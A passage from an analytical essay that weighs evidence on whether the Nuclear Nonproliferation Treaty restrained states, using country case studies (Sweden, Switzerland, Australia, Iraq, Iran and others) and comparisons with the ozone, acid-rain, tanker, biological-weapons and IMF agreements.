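It is harder to show how many countries this cooperation stopped. The Soviet Union might have denied nuclear weapons to its allies even without it. In 1963, five years before the treaty, McNamara already assumed that the Soviets would deny them to three allies. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the regime that superpower cooperation supported. If Coe and Vaynman are right,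 this erosion should make new weapons programmes harder to stop, even if the treaty does not change.

### Limits on nuclear exports

Few countries can build a bomb without buying some equipment or materials abroad. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition between exporters helps nuclear technology spread, because a buyer who dislikes one seller's conditions can turn to another. The great powers can slow the spread if they get exporters to limit sales and attach safeguards. She credits the way this market developed for there being nine nuclear powers rather than 25 or more.

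In 1975, seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main agreement among exporters. Miller lists seven countries that bought uranium-enrichment or plutonium-separation technology from America's European allies before 1980: Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. He found no clear case of a European government backing such a transfer after 1980. But his count excludes private smuggling, including the network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea.

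Sarkar argues that export limits were weak in the 1970s and 1980s because suppliers wanted the business and much of the equipment also had civilian uses. Miller doubts that such limits have much effect without sanctions to enforce them. Export limits applied to both American allies and other countries, so they do not explain why only countries outside the American camp kept starting programmes. But they could slow or defeat a programme without discouraging a government from starting one, and Miller's pattern of new programmes would not show that effect.

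### Domestic politics and norms

The political scientist Etel Solingen traced nuclear decisions to how leaders stay in power. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007) she argued that leaders who rely on exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme would frighten investors and trading partners. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the army or nationalism have less to lose. Her main evidence is the contrast between Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which opened their economies and ended up without the bomb, and more closed Middle Eastern countries such as Iraq and Libya, which kept pursuing it.

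American pressure could also explain the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. South Korea started its weapons programme several years after President Park turned the country towards the world economy, which suggests that an outward-looking economy was not enough to prevent one. The two explanations also overlap, because an exporting country is more exposed to sanctions, and its leaders are more likely to give way if they depend on exporters for support. Domestic politics may therefore help explain why the same American threat stopped some governments and not others.

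Norms are shared beliefs about how a respectable country behaves. *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), by Maria Rost Rublee, uses social psychology to explain how norms might restrain governments. Some leaders come to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless. Others still want them but hold back because they fear disapproval or are copying countries they admire. Rublee studied Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany, and argued that the treaty helped to turn the bomb from a source of prestige into a sign of bad conduct.

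The evidence for norms comes largely from what officials said, and a government that yields to pressure has good reason to say it acted on principle. But if Rublee is right, the treaty works partly through norms, so researchers who treat them as a rival cause will understate the treaty's effect.

An easier version of the argument to test is that countries give up the bomb because they expect nuclear powers to disarm in return. If so, slow disarmament should weaken their commitment. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, reports that statistical and historical studies have found little sign of this. American disarmament policy was not a major factor in whether important countries committed to the nonproliferation regime.

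### Measures that may have backfired

Some measures meant to prevent proliferation may have encouraged it. Nuclear assistance may be one example, given Brown and Kaplow's finding. But nuclear trade can also give a supplier influence. The United States could threaten to withhold reactor fuel and equipment from South Korea only because it had agreed to supply them.

The dispute over the use of force centres on Iraq. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Defenders of the strike say it deprived Saddam Hussein of a source of plutonium. They can cite Hal Brands and David Palkki, who found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam had already spoken in the late 1970s of needing a bomb for a future war with Israel.

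Critics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to use the reactor for weapons. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route, but Iraq was still close to a bomb by 1991.

The strike may therefore have increased Iraq's determination while reducing its means. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. His earlier remarks show that he wanted a weapon, but not that he had ordered one. Braut-Hegghammer's account makes it hard to call the strike a clear success, although a slower secret programme may have been better than an early plutonium bomb.

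Threats of sanctions work best if leaders believe that giving up a programme will spare them, so punishing a country that has complied can also weaken later threats. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had dismantled its programmes, and the United States then overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 (Center for a New American Security, 2019).

### How to divide the credit

Several scholars give different main reasons why states did not build nuclear weapons. Miller's thesis points to the threat of American sanctions, and Gheorghe points to the nuclear market. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a book discussed by Amadae, Miller and colleagues, Rebecca Davis Gibbons credits the nonproliferation regime above any other factor, but argues that it worked because the United States led it. These claims conflict if each cause stopped a separate set of countries, but much less if some countries held back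 only because several measures worked together.

Suppose ten countries are tempted to build a bomb, and the only measures available are a treaty and security guarantees. The table shows how many of the ten build a bomb in each of two imaginary worlds. Each measure alone has the same effect in both worlds, but the effect of using them together differs.

| Measures in force | Countries that build if the measures reinforce each other | Countries that build if the measures overlap |
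|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Treaty alone | 6 | 6 |
| Guarantees alone | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

In the first world, the treaty and the guarantees together keep six states from building nuclear weapons. Removing the treaty alone would raise the number of nuclear powers from two to five, so the treaty seems to have prevented three. Removing the guarantees alone would raise it from two to six, so they seem to have prevented four. These estimates add up to seven, one more than the two measures prevented together.

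In the simplest case, the treaty alone would stop two countries, security guarantees alone would stop three others, and one more would hold back only if both were in place. That last country would build weapons if either measure were removed, so it counts toward the effect of each.

"Credit" can then mean at least three things. If a government is deciding whether to abandon the treaty, the relevant figure is the three additional nuclear powers that would emerge with everything else still in place. The treaty alone would mean two fewer nuclear powers, which is the figure to use when considering a treaty for countries without guarantees. Averaging the two figures gives the treaty 2.5 and the guarantees 3.5, so the shares add up to six. With two measures, this is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but it does not identify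 which countries the treaty stopped.

In the second world, either measure alone would be enough to hold some countries back. Removing only the treaty adds one nuclear power and removing only the guarantees adds two, but removing both adds four. Studying one cause at a time would therefore understate the importance of both. This may be one reason why, according to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, most accounts that emphasise other causes find the treaty irrelevant or marginal.

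In some countries, any one of several restraints was probably enough to prevent a bomb, while in others the restraints reinforced each other. Canada had American protection and strong domestic opposition to a bomb, and either might have been enough. Verdier's account suggests the second pattern for other countries. He divides them by how much they would lose by giving up the bomb. For countries that would lose little, such as Mexico, the treaty's own terms were enough. For those with a moderate amount to lose, the superpowers had to add guarantees or threats. Those with the most to lose stayed out of the treaty and faced penalties. Removing the extra guarantees and threats would mainly affect the middle group, while the first group would stay in the treaty.

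The treaty's effect therefore differs from that of the whole regime, and the size of the difference depends partly on whether alliance guarantees count as part of the regime. NATO, for example, was founded in 1949 to deter the Soviet Union. In the first imaginary world, the regime prevented six nuclear powers if the guarantees count as part of it, but only three if they would have existed anyway.

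The other measures might also have been different without the treaty. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty makes sanctions easier to justify, because it spells out what countries may not do. Without it, the United States might have found fewer partners for sanctions, or offered more guarantees to compensate. US policy also affected the treaty, since the United States helped create it and pressed other countries to ratify it.

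Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate that treaty membership reduced pursuit of nuclear weapons by 83 percent measures an even narrower effect. They compared members with non-members, but after 1970 the treaty existed for both groups, and both were later subject to American sanctions laws and export limits. The estimate therefore covers only the effect of a country's own membership under those conditions. It leaves out any non-member that held back because its neighbours had joined, and any restraint that sanctions produced equally in both groups.

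## What do the records of individual countries show?

Statistics can at best estimate the treaty's average effect on its members. To find out whether it restrained a particular country, historians use process tracing, in which they test a causal claim against the detailed record of how one decision was made. They work out what the record should contain if the treaty mattered and if it didn't, then compare both predictions with the actual record.

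If the treaty restrained a government, three things should be true. First, the government was seriously considering a bomb and could have built or bought one. Second, its officials cited the treaty in papers they did not expect outsiders to read. Third, the government changed course after joining the treaty, or once it expected to join.

The table shows how much each finding should change the view of a historian who starts with even odds that the treaty mattered. The figures in the second and third columns are invented. The last two columns are calculated from them with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

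| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the treaty mattered | Chance of finding it if the treaty did not matter | Probability that the treaty mattered, if the historian finds it | Probability that the treaty mattered, if the historian does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live weapons option | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| A change of course | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| A private paper citing the treaty | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

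If a government never seriously considered building nuclear weapons, the claim that a treaty restrained it is close to refuted. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to survive but passing proves little. A private government paper that gives the treaty as a reason for holding back is a "smoking gun". Finding one strongly supports the claim, but failing to find one barely counts against it, since officials often don't write down their reasons and governments withhold files.

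Such a paper is most convincing when its author wanted the bomb and complained that the treaty was an obstacle. An official who opposed the bomb for its cost may cite the treaty only because it is a respectable argument.

### Sweden and Switzerland

Both of these neutral countries planned for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Sweden's defence research institute produced five major studies of how to make them. By 1968, Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010).

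Jonter attributes Sweden's decision to stop pursuing nuclear weapons to public opposition, American discouragement, stronger international norms, and a conflict between the civilian and military aims of its nuclear programme. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, a conference report (Jonter and Rosengren 2013), puts most weight on the last of these. Sweden had planned to make its plutonium within the civilian energy programme. This was slow, and it made Sweden dependent on American material and technology that it could use only for peaceful purposes. The delay also gave opponents of the bomb time to organise.

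These causes were at work well before the treaty. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that Sweden's weapons ambitions and research had already ceased by the time it signed the treaty in August 1968, and that the government and the military had concluded that a bomb would draw Soviet attention. But Sweden had been taking part in the negotiations for years before signing, and Jonter and Rosengren describe a double policy in which it worked for a treaty while keeping the weapons option in case the talks failed. The treaty therefore helped in Sweden's case, because the prospect of it made the weapons option easier to give up, but it was probably not necessary.

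Switzerland's government declared in 1958 that its army should have the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a government history based on internal files, reports that by May 1964 military planners wanted 50 bombs for the country's new Mirage fighters. But a few days earlier, the government had asked parliament for more than 500 million extra francs for the fighters. The resulting scandal led to the modern Swiss state's first parliamentary investigation, and parliament cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57. The military had also wanted 20 million francs to look for uranium and study weapons technology, but in June the cabinet agreed to pay for only one specialist.

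A budget scandal had stalled Switzerland's nuclear weapons programme four years before the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature. In 1968 planners proposed building 400 warheads within 15 years, but the defence minister, Nello Celio, refused their request for a secret committee. Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977. A small committee kept studying the nuclear option until 1988, in case the treaty collapsed and, for example, Germany acquired nuclear weapons. It met 27 times in almost 20 years, and its budget for 1970 to 1972 was about 68,000 francs.

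The treaty was not needed to stop Switzerland's plans for a bomb, but it helped keep them from resuming. Under Swiss defence policy in 1966, only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force the country to decide whether to acquire them, so a treaty that restrained Germany also removed a Swiss reason for a bomb. In 1981 the government put its secret uranium stock under international control. Stussi-Lauterburg takes this as a sign that ministers by then had little doubt the treaty would last.

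### Australia

Australia's archives come closest to showing that the treaty had an effect. In *Surprise Down Under*, Walsh (1997) found that Australian officials asked Britain about buying tactical nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and that the cabinet commissioned studies of building a bomb in Australia after China's test in 1964. In *Isotopes and Identity*, Hymans (2000) doubts that Robert Menzies, prime minister until 1966, wanted a bomb under Australia's sole control, and thinks he wanted firmer promises from Britain and the United States. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, more clearly wanted an Australian bomb, having called for a national nuclear deterrent as early as 1957.

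Australian supporters of the bomb treated the treaty as an obstacle. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a collection of documents from the foreign ministry (DFAT), shows the ministry's predecessor pressing for an early signature while other agencies tried to keep the weapons option. American officials who visited in 1968 found the Australians very interested in how far they could go towards a weapon without breaking the treaty. Gorton's government also planned a power reactor at Jervis Bay. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 1945-1974*, a review of the documents, the reactor's real purpose was to provide fuel for weapons. This is the most convincing kind of evidence, because people who wanted a bomb were unlikely to fight a treaty they expected to ignore.

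Signing the treaty changed little for Australia. The cabinet decided on 18 February 1970 to sign on the understanding that this did not "in any sense commit the Government to ratification", according to a footnote to *Submission from Corkery to McMahon* (Corkery, 1970), a foreign ministry paper. Walsh points out that countries that signed before the treaty took effect were not bound until they ratified it, while later signatories were bound at once. Australia signed on 27 February, about a week before the treaty took effect, possibly to keep the nuclear option open.

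Policy changed with the country's leaders. William McMahon replaced Gorton in 1971 and shelved the Jervis Bay reactor, citing the treaty and the cost. But McMahon already supported the treaty and doubted the nuclear plans, so his stated reasons are weaker evidence than his opponents' complaints. The Labor Party, which had favoured ratification for years, won the 1972 election, then ratified the treaty and cancelled the reactor.

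Hymans attributes the change to a new national identity. After the Vietnam War, Australia's leaders were confident of their country's strength and no longer feared Asian communism, so they saw no need for a bomb. If he is right, Labor would have given up the option without a treaty. Walsh puts more weight on a long contest between the military and the atomic energy agency on one side and the foreign ministry and the treasury on the other. In his account the treaty mattered more, because it forced the cabinet to make a decision it could otherwise have kept putting off.

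Events after ratification also provide some evidence that the treaty had an effect. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the Liberals, some of whom had talked publicly of keeping a nuclear option, returned to power in 1975, but they kept to the treaty. Ratification may have made the nuclear option harder to revive, or too few people may have wanted it by then. The treaty clearly helped in Australia, but nobody has shown that it was necessary.

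### Japan and Ukraine

Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014) reports that Japan set up several secret commissions to study its nuclear options after China's nuclear test, and that they continued into the early 1970s. Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could lead Japan to seek a bomb. India then tested a device, but Japan ratified the Nonproliferation Treaty two years later. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, an article on the response to India's test, links such ratifications to a tougher American and Canadian policy that included threats.

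Japan's main reason for restraint seems to have been American protection, though the treaty also helped. The clearest sign of the treaty's influence came later, in an internal Japanese defence study of 1994–95. It concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve the country's goals and listed several disadvantages, including the harm from a breakdown of the nonproliferation regime.

Ukraine inherited part of the Soviet arsenal in 1991, so it had to decide whether to keep nuclear weapons rather than whether to build them. To keep them, it would have had to take control of the warheads from Moscow, which held the launch codes, and then pay to maintain them. In return for giving them up, Ukraine received reactor fuel, American money, and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. The assurances were signed in December 1994, on the day Ukraine joined the Nonproliferation Treaty.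 Russia broke its assurances in 2014 when it seized Crimea.

The Nonproliferation Treaty helped by giving the other governments a common demand. It has no category for a new nuclear power, so Ukraine could not join and keep the weapons. But the United States and Russia each had their own reasons for wanting the warheads out of Ukraine and would have pressed for this anyway, so the treaty was probably not necessary for their removal.

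### Betts's challenge

Richard Betts, who called the treaty an effect of nonproliferation, argued that if the treaty prevents proliferation, its supporters should be able to name a country that would have sought the bomb without its treaty commitment, but he could think of none.

None of these five countries clearly meets the challenge. Australia comes nearest, but the government that most wanted the option of building a bomb signed the treaty partly to keep that option open, and the government that gave it up had little use for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan do not meet the challenge either, because American threats were the main restraint there.

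But Betts's test is too strict to show that the treaty did nothing. A case counts only if the treaty alone changed the decision, and each of these governments had several reasons for restraint. The test also covers only the effect of a country's own commitment, while the Swedes and the Swiss cared a great deal about what other countries would do. In all five cases the treaty seems to have made restraint somewhat easier to choose or to keep up.

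### Members that broke the treaty

Kaplow counts 16 countries, besides the five recognised nuclear powers, that had an active weapons programme at some point between 1968 and 2010. Nine of them belonged to the treaty for at least part of that time. That is four more than are on Bressler's list of cheats, because Kaplow also includes Taiwan, South Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia.

Iraq shows how badly inspections could fail. By 1991 it had roughly 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to CSIS, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Inspectors visited sites next to some of the secret nuclear work but found nothing wrong, because they checked only what Iraq had declared.

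By 2003 the situation had reversed. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of Iraq's nuclear facilities in the 1990s. When they returned in late 2002, a United Nations team under Hans Blix found no evidence of active programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear work. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

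The regime had succeeded in Iraq, but the governments that went to war believed it had failed. They gave the inspectors little credit partly because inspectors had also found nothing before 1991. The later inspections were far more intrusive, so finding nothing should have counted for much more. Besides the treaty, the success required a lost war, years of sanctions and inspection powers well beyond what the treaty provides.

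The treaty did not deter Libya, which ratified it in 1975 and pursued a bomb until 2003. Libya admitted to the programme, which inspectors had not exposed, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. The IAEA then checked that Libya kept its promise to stop, and these inspections made its disarmament believable.

The treaty hindered North Korea's pursuit of a bomb but did not stop it. Inspectors detected cheating in 1992, when they found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. CSIS infers from North Korea's later withdrawal from the treaty that its leaders thought a bomb would be easier to pursue without inspectors present.

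Iran's secret nuclear work became public in the early 2000s, and IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described it in detail. In 2007 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in late 2003, mainly because of international pressure. If they were right, exposure probably contributed to the halt, although the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq in spring 2003 is an obvious alternative explanation. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear activities, and the IAEA verified Iran's compliance with it. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

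It is too early to judge whether the treaty has kept Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and Iranian lawmakers have threatened to leave the treaty, but Iran has so far neither left nor tested a weapon. Even if it never does either, historians will need Iranian records to separate the treaty's effect from the effects of sanctions and air strikes by two countries.

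### How a good record encourages restraint

The Swiss kept studying a bomb in case the treaty failed, and the Japanese worried about how a breakdown would harm them. This reasoning fits Kaplow's theory that governments use the regime's record to judge whether others will comply. When the United Nations asked governments in 1962 what it would take for them to renounce nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied said their neighbours would have to do the same.

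In his statistical test, Kaplow measured the record by the change over three years in the number of members with weapons programmes. After he controlled for wealth, rivals, alliances and other factors, each additional violator was associated with roughly double the odds that a member had a programme. This effect appeared only once at least about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. That fits the theory, because a clean record is not reassuring if nobody can detect cheating.

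The 2014 paper's count of violators includes the country whose behaviour the count is meant to explain. A government that starts a programme raises the count itself, which would produce some of the correlation even if governments ignored one another. Kaplow also points to the 1990s, when 51 countries joined the treaty and no country began a new programme. But the Cold War had just ended, which may explain much of both.

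The historical cases make the theory more believable than the regression alone does. In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) uses Japan as the main example in the chapter *Compliance*. In the chapter *Membership*, he uses Australia and Switzerland to argue that governments also decide whether to join based on how well the regime seems to be working.

If he is right, a loss of confidence could reinforce itself. Suppose five members are tempted to cheat. The first cheats whatever the others do, the second cheats once there is one violator, the third once there are two, and so on, until all five are cheating. But if the second country waits for two violators, only the first cheats. Two regimes with almost identical members could therefore end up very differently, and an observer could not easily tell beforehand which was fragile. Exposing a cheat also has mixed effects, since it shows both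 that inspections work and that members are cheating.

As early as 2020, *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, by Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, warned that American allies were losing trust in American protection. In October 2025 Sweden's supreme commander, Michael Claesson, had to deny rumours that his country might restart its nuclear weapons programme (Allen 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). The denial shows that people had begun to ask about a Swedish bomb again, nearly 60 years after Sweden signed the treaty, but it is not evidence of one.

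### What case studies miss

Historians tend to study countries that came close to getting a bomb. Walsh complains that American scholars almost never looked at Australia because they assumed it had no reason to want nuclear weapons. We cannot tell from a few striking cases what share of the treaty's members it restrained. The first test would also miss any government that never considered a bomb because the treaty had already settled the matter. Historians would find no live option there and wrongly count the treaty as irrelevant.

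The open archives are mostly those of democracies that gave up the bomb. Sweden and Switzerland have declassified large parts of their records, while those of North Korea and Iran remain closed. Jonter argues, in Jonter and Rosengren, that the shortage of reliable documents has made scholars rely more on theory. The pressures that restrained Swiss ministers, who had to answer to an angry parliament, may not restrain a dictator.

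Officials also give reasons that suit them, sometimes only after the event. Gorton announced in October 1969 that Australia would not sign the treaty without major changes, and four months later he announced that it would sign. Walsh lists American pressure, party politics, and the example of Japan and West Germany among the possible explanations, but says the evidence for all of them is limited. Documents from the time also conflict about what signing meant, so a historian who found only one of them could misjudge the government's intentions. The cabinet had recorded that signing committed Australia to nothing, but two months after the signature, Corkery, a senior foreign ministry official, wrote that Australia had signed in good faith and would try to settle its remaining concerns so that it could ratify.

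## Which other treaties have had measurable effects?

Researchers have measured the effects of some other treaties much better than those of the Nonproliferation Treaty. They do best when they can observe the outcome without relying on the governments concerned, and when they can reliably estimate what would have happened without the treaty, for example from a physical model or from similar countries that the treaty did not bind. The effect also has to be large compared with other changes at the time. The Nonproliferation Treaty meets these conditions poorly because some members ran secret programmes, nearly every country joined, and American sanctions overlapped with it.

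### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, so scientists can't compare members with non-members today and instead simulate a world without the rules.

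The models start from an assumed path of emissions and calculate how the gases rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Losing ozone changes temperatures and winds, which affect how much more ozone disappears, so the models have to calculate chemistry, radiation and air circulation together.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3 percent a year without regulation. In their simulation, the world had 17 percent less ozone in 2020 than in 1980, and 67 percent less in 2065. Large losses near the poles lasted all year instead of seasonally. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had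 more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes in summer.

In 2015 the atmospheric chemist Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues used simulations to estimate that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013 without the Montreal Protocol. In a 2021 simulation, Paul Young and colleagues estimated that the world would have warmed by about an extra 2.5 degrees Celsius by 2100 without the protocol. Most of that warming would come from CFCs, which are greenhouse gases, and the rest from plants absorbing less carbon dioxide because of damage from ultraviolet radiation.

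The long-range losses depend heavily on the assumed growth in emissions. The table shows how much production would have grown from its 1987 level at different rates. These figures come from simple compounding, not an atmospheric model.

| Assumed growth per year | Production in 2020 (1987 = 1) | Production in 2065 (1987 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 45 |

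Which row is right depends on industry and politics, so it cannot be settled by chemistry. CFC production grew quickly until 1974, when scientists first warned about ozone. The United States and a few other countries then banned most CFC spray cans, and world production fell for several years before rising again. Three percent growth is a reasonable guess for the years after 1987. The direction of the result is much more certain, because the main CFCs last for roughly 50 to 100 years in the atmosphere. Even constant production would have kept raising their concentration for decades.

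The simulation by Newman and colleagues also removes all regulation, including national bans that came before the protocol. Some governments would probably have acted without a treaty after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' early cuts were consistent with national self-interest. The simulations are strong evidence that controlling CFCs prevented great damage, but they do not show how much of that control was due to the treaty. The treaty probably mattered most for countries that would not have acted alone, since it restricted trade with non-members and later paid developing countries to switch to other chemicals.

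Scientists can also detect cheating without anyone's permission. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, based on air measurements, that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, even though governments were reporting almost no production. Data from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Scientists have no comparable instrument for detecting a secret weapons design office.

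### Sulphur in Europe

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which 21 countries signed, required its members to cut sulphur emissions, a main cause of acid rain, by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Members met this target, and several studies from the 1990s and 2000 concluded that emissions had fallen further than they would have without the protocol.

But countries had chosen whether to take part, and some were already moving from coal to gas or nuclear power, so keeping the promise took little extra effort. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, treated this choice as the central difficulty. They found that the countries that ratified had cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect after accounting for the choice to join.

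In an invented example, emissions fall by 40 percent in the protocol's member countries and by 25 percent elsewhere between 1985 and 1993. The 15-point gap measures the protocol's effect only if emissions in both groups would have fallen by the same percentage without it. If members' emissions had already been falling one point a year faster than emissions elsewhere, eight more years of that trend would explain eight of the 15 points.

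A later analysis published by LSE reached a more favourable result. It covered the Helsinki Protocol and two that followed, the 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides and the 1991 Geneva Protocol on volatile organic compounds (vapours that help form smog). The study used a new global dataset to estimate how emissions of each pollutant would have changed without ratification, and concluded that the protocols had directly caused sizeable reductions.

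A global dataset offers many more countries for a baseline than a comparison within Europe, but it could credit the protocols with cuts that European Community law produced. The Community adopted its own limits on large power plants in 1988, and those limits did not apply in Asia or Latin America. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, a review of the wider agreement to which these protocols belong, accepts that there is no definitive way to assess such a regime. The evidence now favours some effect for the protocols taken together, but the case for Helsinki alone remains weak because its 30 percent cut was close to what many of its members were going to make anyway.

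### Two rules for the same tankers

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable on the return voyage, then pump it into the sea along with the oil left in the tanks. Governments tried two ways of stopping this. One was to limit what a captain could discharge. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits how close to land a tanker can discharge oil, how fast and how much in total, according to a teaching page from the University of Oregon. The other was to make owners install equipment, such as separate tanks for seawater.

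Ronald Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that far more tanker owners obeyed the equipment rule than captains obeyed the limits on discharging oil. People had a strong financial reason to break both rules, which applied to the same countries over the same period.

The comparison is strong because the same governments had accepted both rules, so their general attitude to pollution cannot explain why one worked better than the other. The price of oil, public anger about dirty beaches or the state of the shipping business could explain the difference only if it affected the two rules differently. In the Helsinki study, by contrast, members may have cared more about pollution than non-members did.

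The rule requiring separate tanks probably worked partly because an inspector in port could check for them, whereas nobody watches a tanker at night in the middle of an ocean. Shipbuilders, insurers and the companies that certify ships all had to approve the equipment, and a port could detain a ship that lacked it. Separate tanks also left crews with much less oily water to dump, which removed most of the opportunity to pollute.

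The design shows that one rule worked better than another, but it doesn't show how much oil would have entered the sea if neither had existed. Illegal discharges are also harder to count than tanks, so the exact difference in compliance is uncertain. Some equipment saved oil that owners could sell, so a few owners might have bought it anyway.

This design would be hard to copy for nuclear inspections. Researchers could compare the older inspections of declared sites with the stricter ones under the Additional Protocol, but each country decides whether to accept the stricter ones, so the comparison would again be open to selection bias.

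### A ban that seemed to be obeyed

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, along with the United States and Britain.

Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme while the convention was coming into force. In 1973 and 1974 they created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

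In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

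A researcher who counted proven violations in 1988 would have missed one of the largest weapons programmes of its kind in history. If a secret programme has a 5 percent chance of being conclusively exposed each year, it has a 49 percent chance of going unexposed for the 14 years from 1975 to 1989. A country with no programme would have a clean record unless it was falsely accused. Fourteen clean years should therefore only halve an observer's odds that the country was cheating.

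Soviet violations do not show that the Biological Weapons Convention restrained nobody. But the well-known American renunciation is weak evidence that it restrained anyone, because President Nixon ended the US offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed. Without inspections, it is hard to distinguish countries that gave up biological weapons because of the convention from those that had no use for them or hid them well.

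### One IMF commitment, four answers

The longest methodological dispute over whether treaties work concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement, even though the data on compliance are good. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Governments publish their payment rules and the IMF reviews them, so researchers know in almost every case who complied and when.

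Simmons (2000) found that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, which commits them not to restrict payments for current international transactions, were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than comparable countries that had not. Von Stein suspected that much of this difference reflected unmeasured motives, such as a government's belief in open markets.

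Behaviour before signing supported that suspicion. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, von Stein found that the share with payment restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the years just before they signed. In the last four years before signing, they already behaved like countries that had signed. To correct for hidden motives, von Stein jointly modelled the decision to sign and the later decision to restrict payments, allowing the unexplained influences on the two to be correlated. The estimated effect of signing fell to 13 points in the first year after a country had lifted its restrictions, and almost disappeared after that.

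Simmons and Hopkins replied that improvement before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty, since a government that expects to be bound has reason to prepare. Von Stein had anticipated this argument. The IMF usually pressed countries to lift their restrictions before encouraging them to sign. Some countries also restored restrictions after signing, which a government building a reputation would try to avoid. These facts suggest that selection was the main reason for the early improvement, although some governments may also have been preparing to be bound.

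Simmons and Hopkins also objected that von Stein had changed several things at once. When they reran von Stein's model without the correction for hidden motives, the estimate for countries that had restricted payments in the past year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other modeling choices, especially how each handled the time since a country's last restriction.

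They then tried to match 66 countries that had signed with similar periods in countries that had not, using membership of the world trade agreement and openness to foreign capital as signs of political will. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66. Among these, signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the uncertainty range was wide, from about 4 to 43 points.

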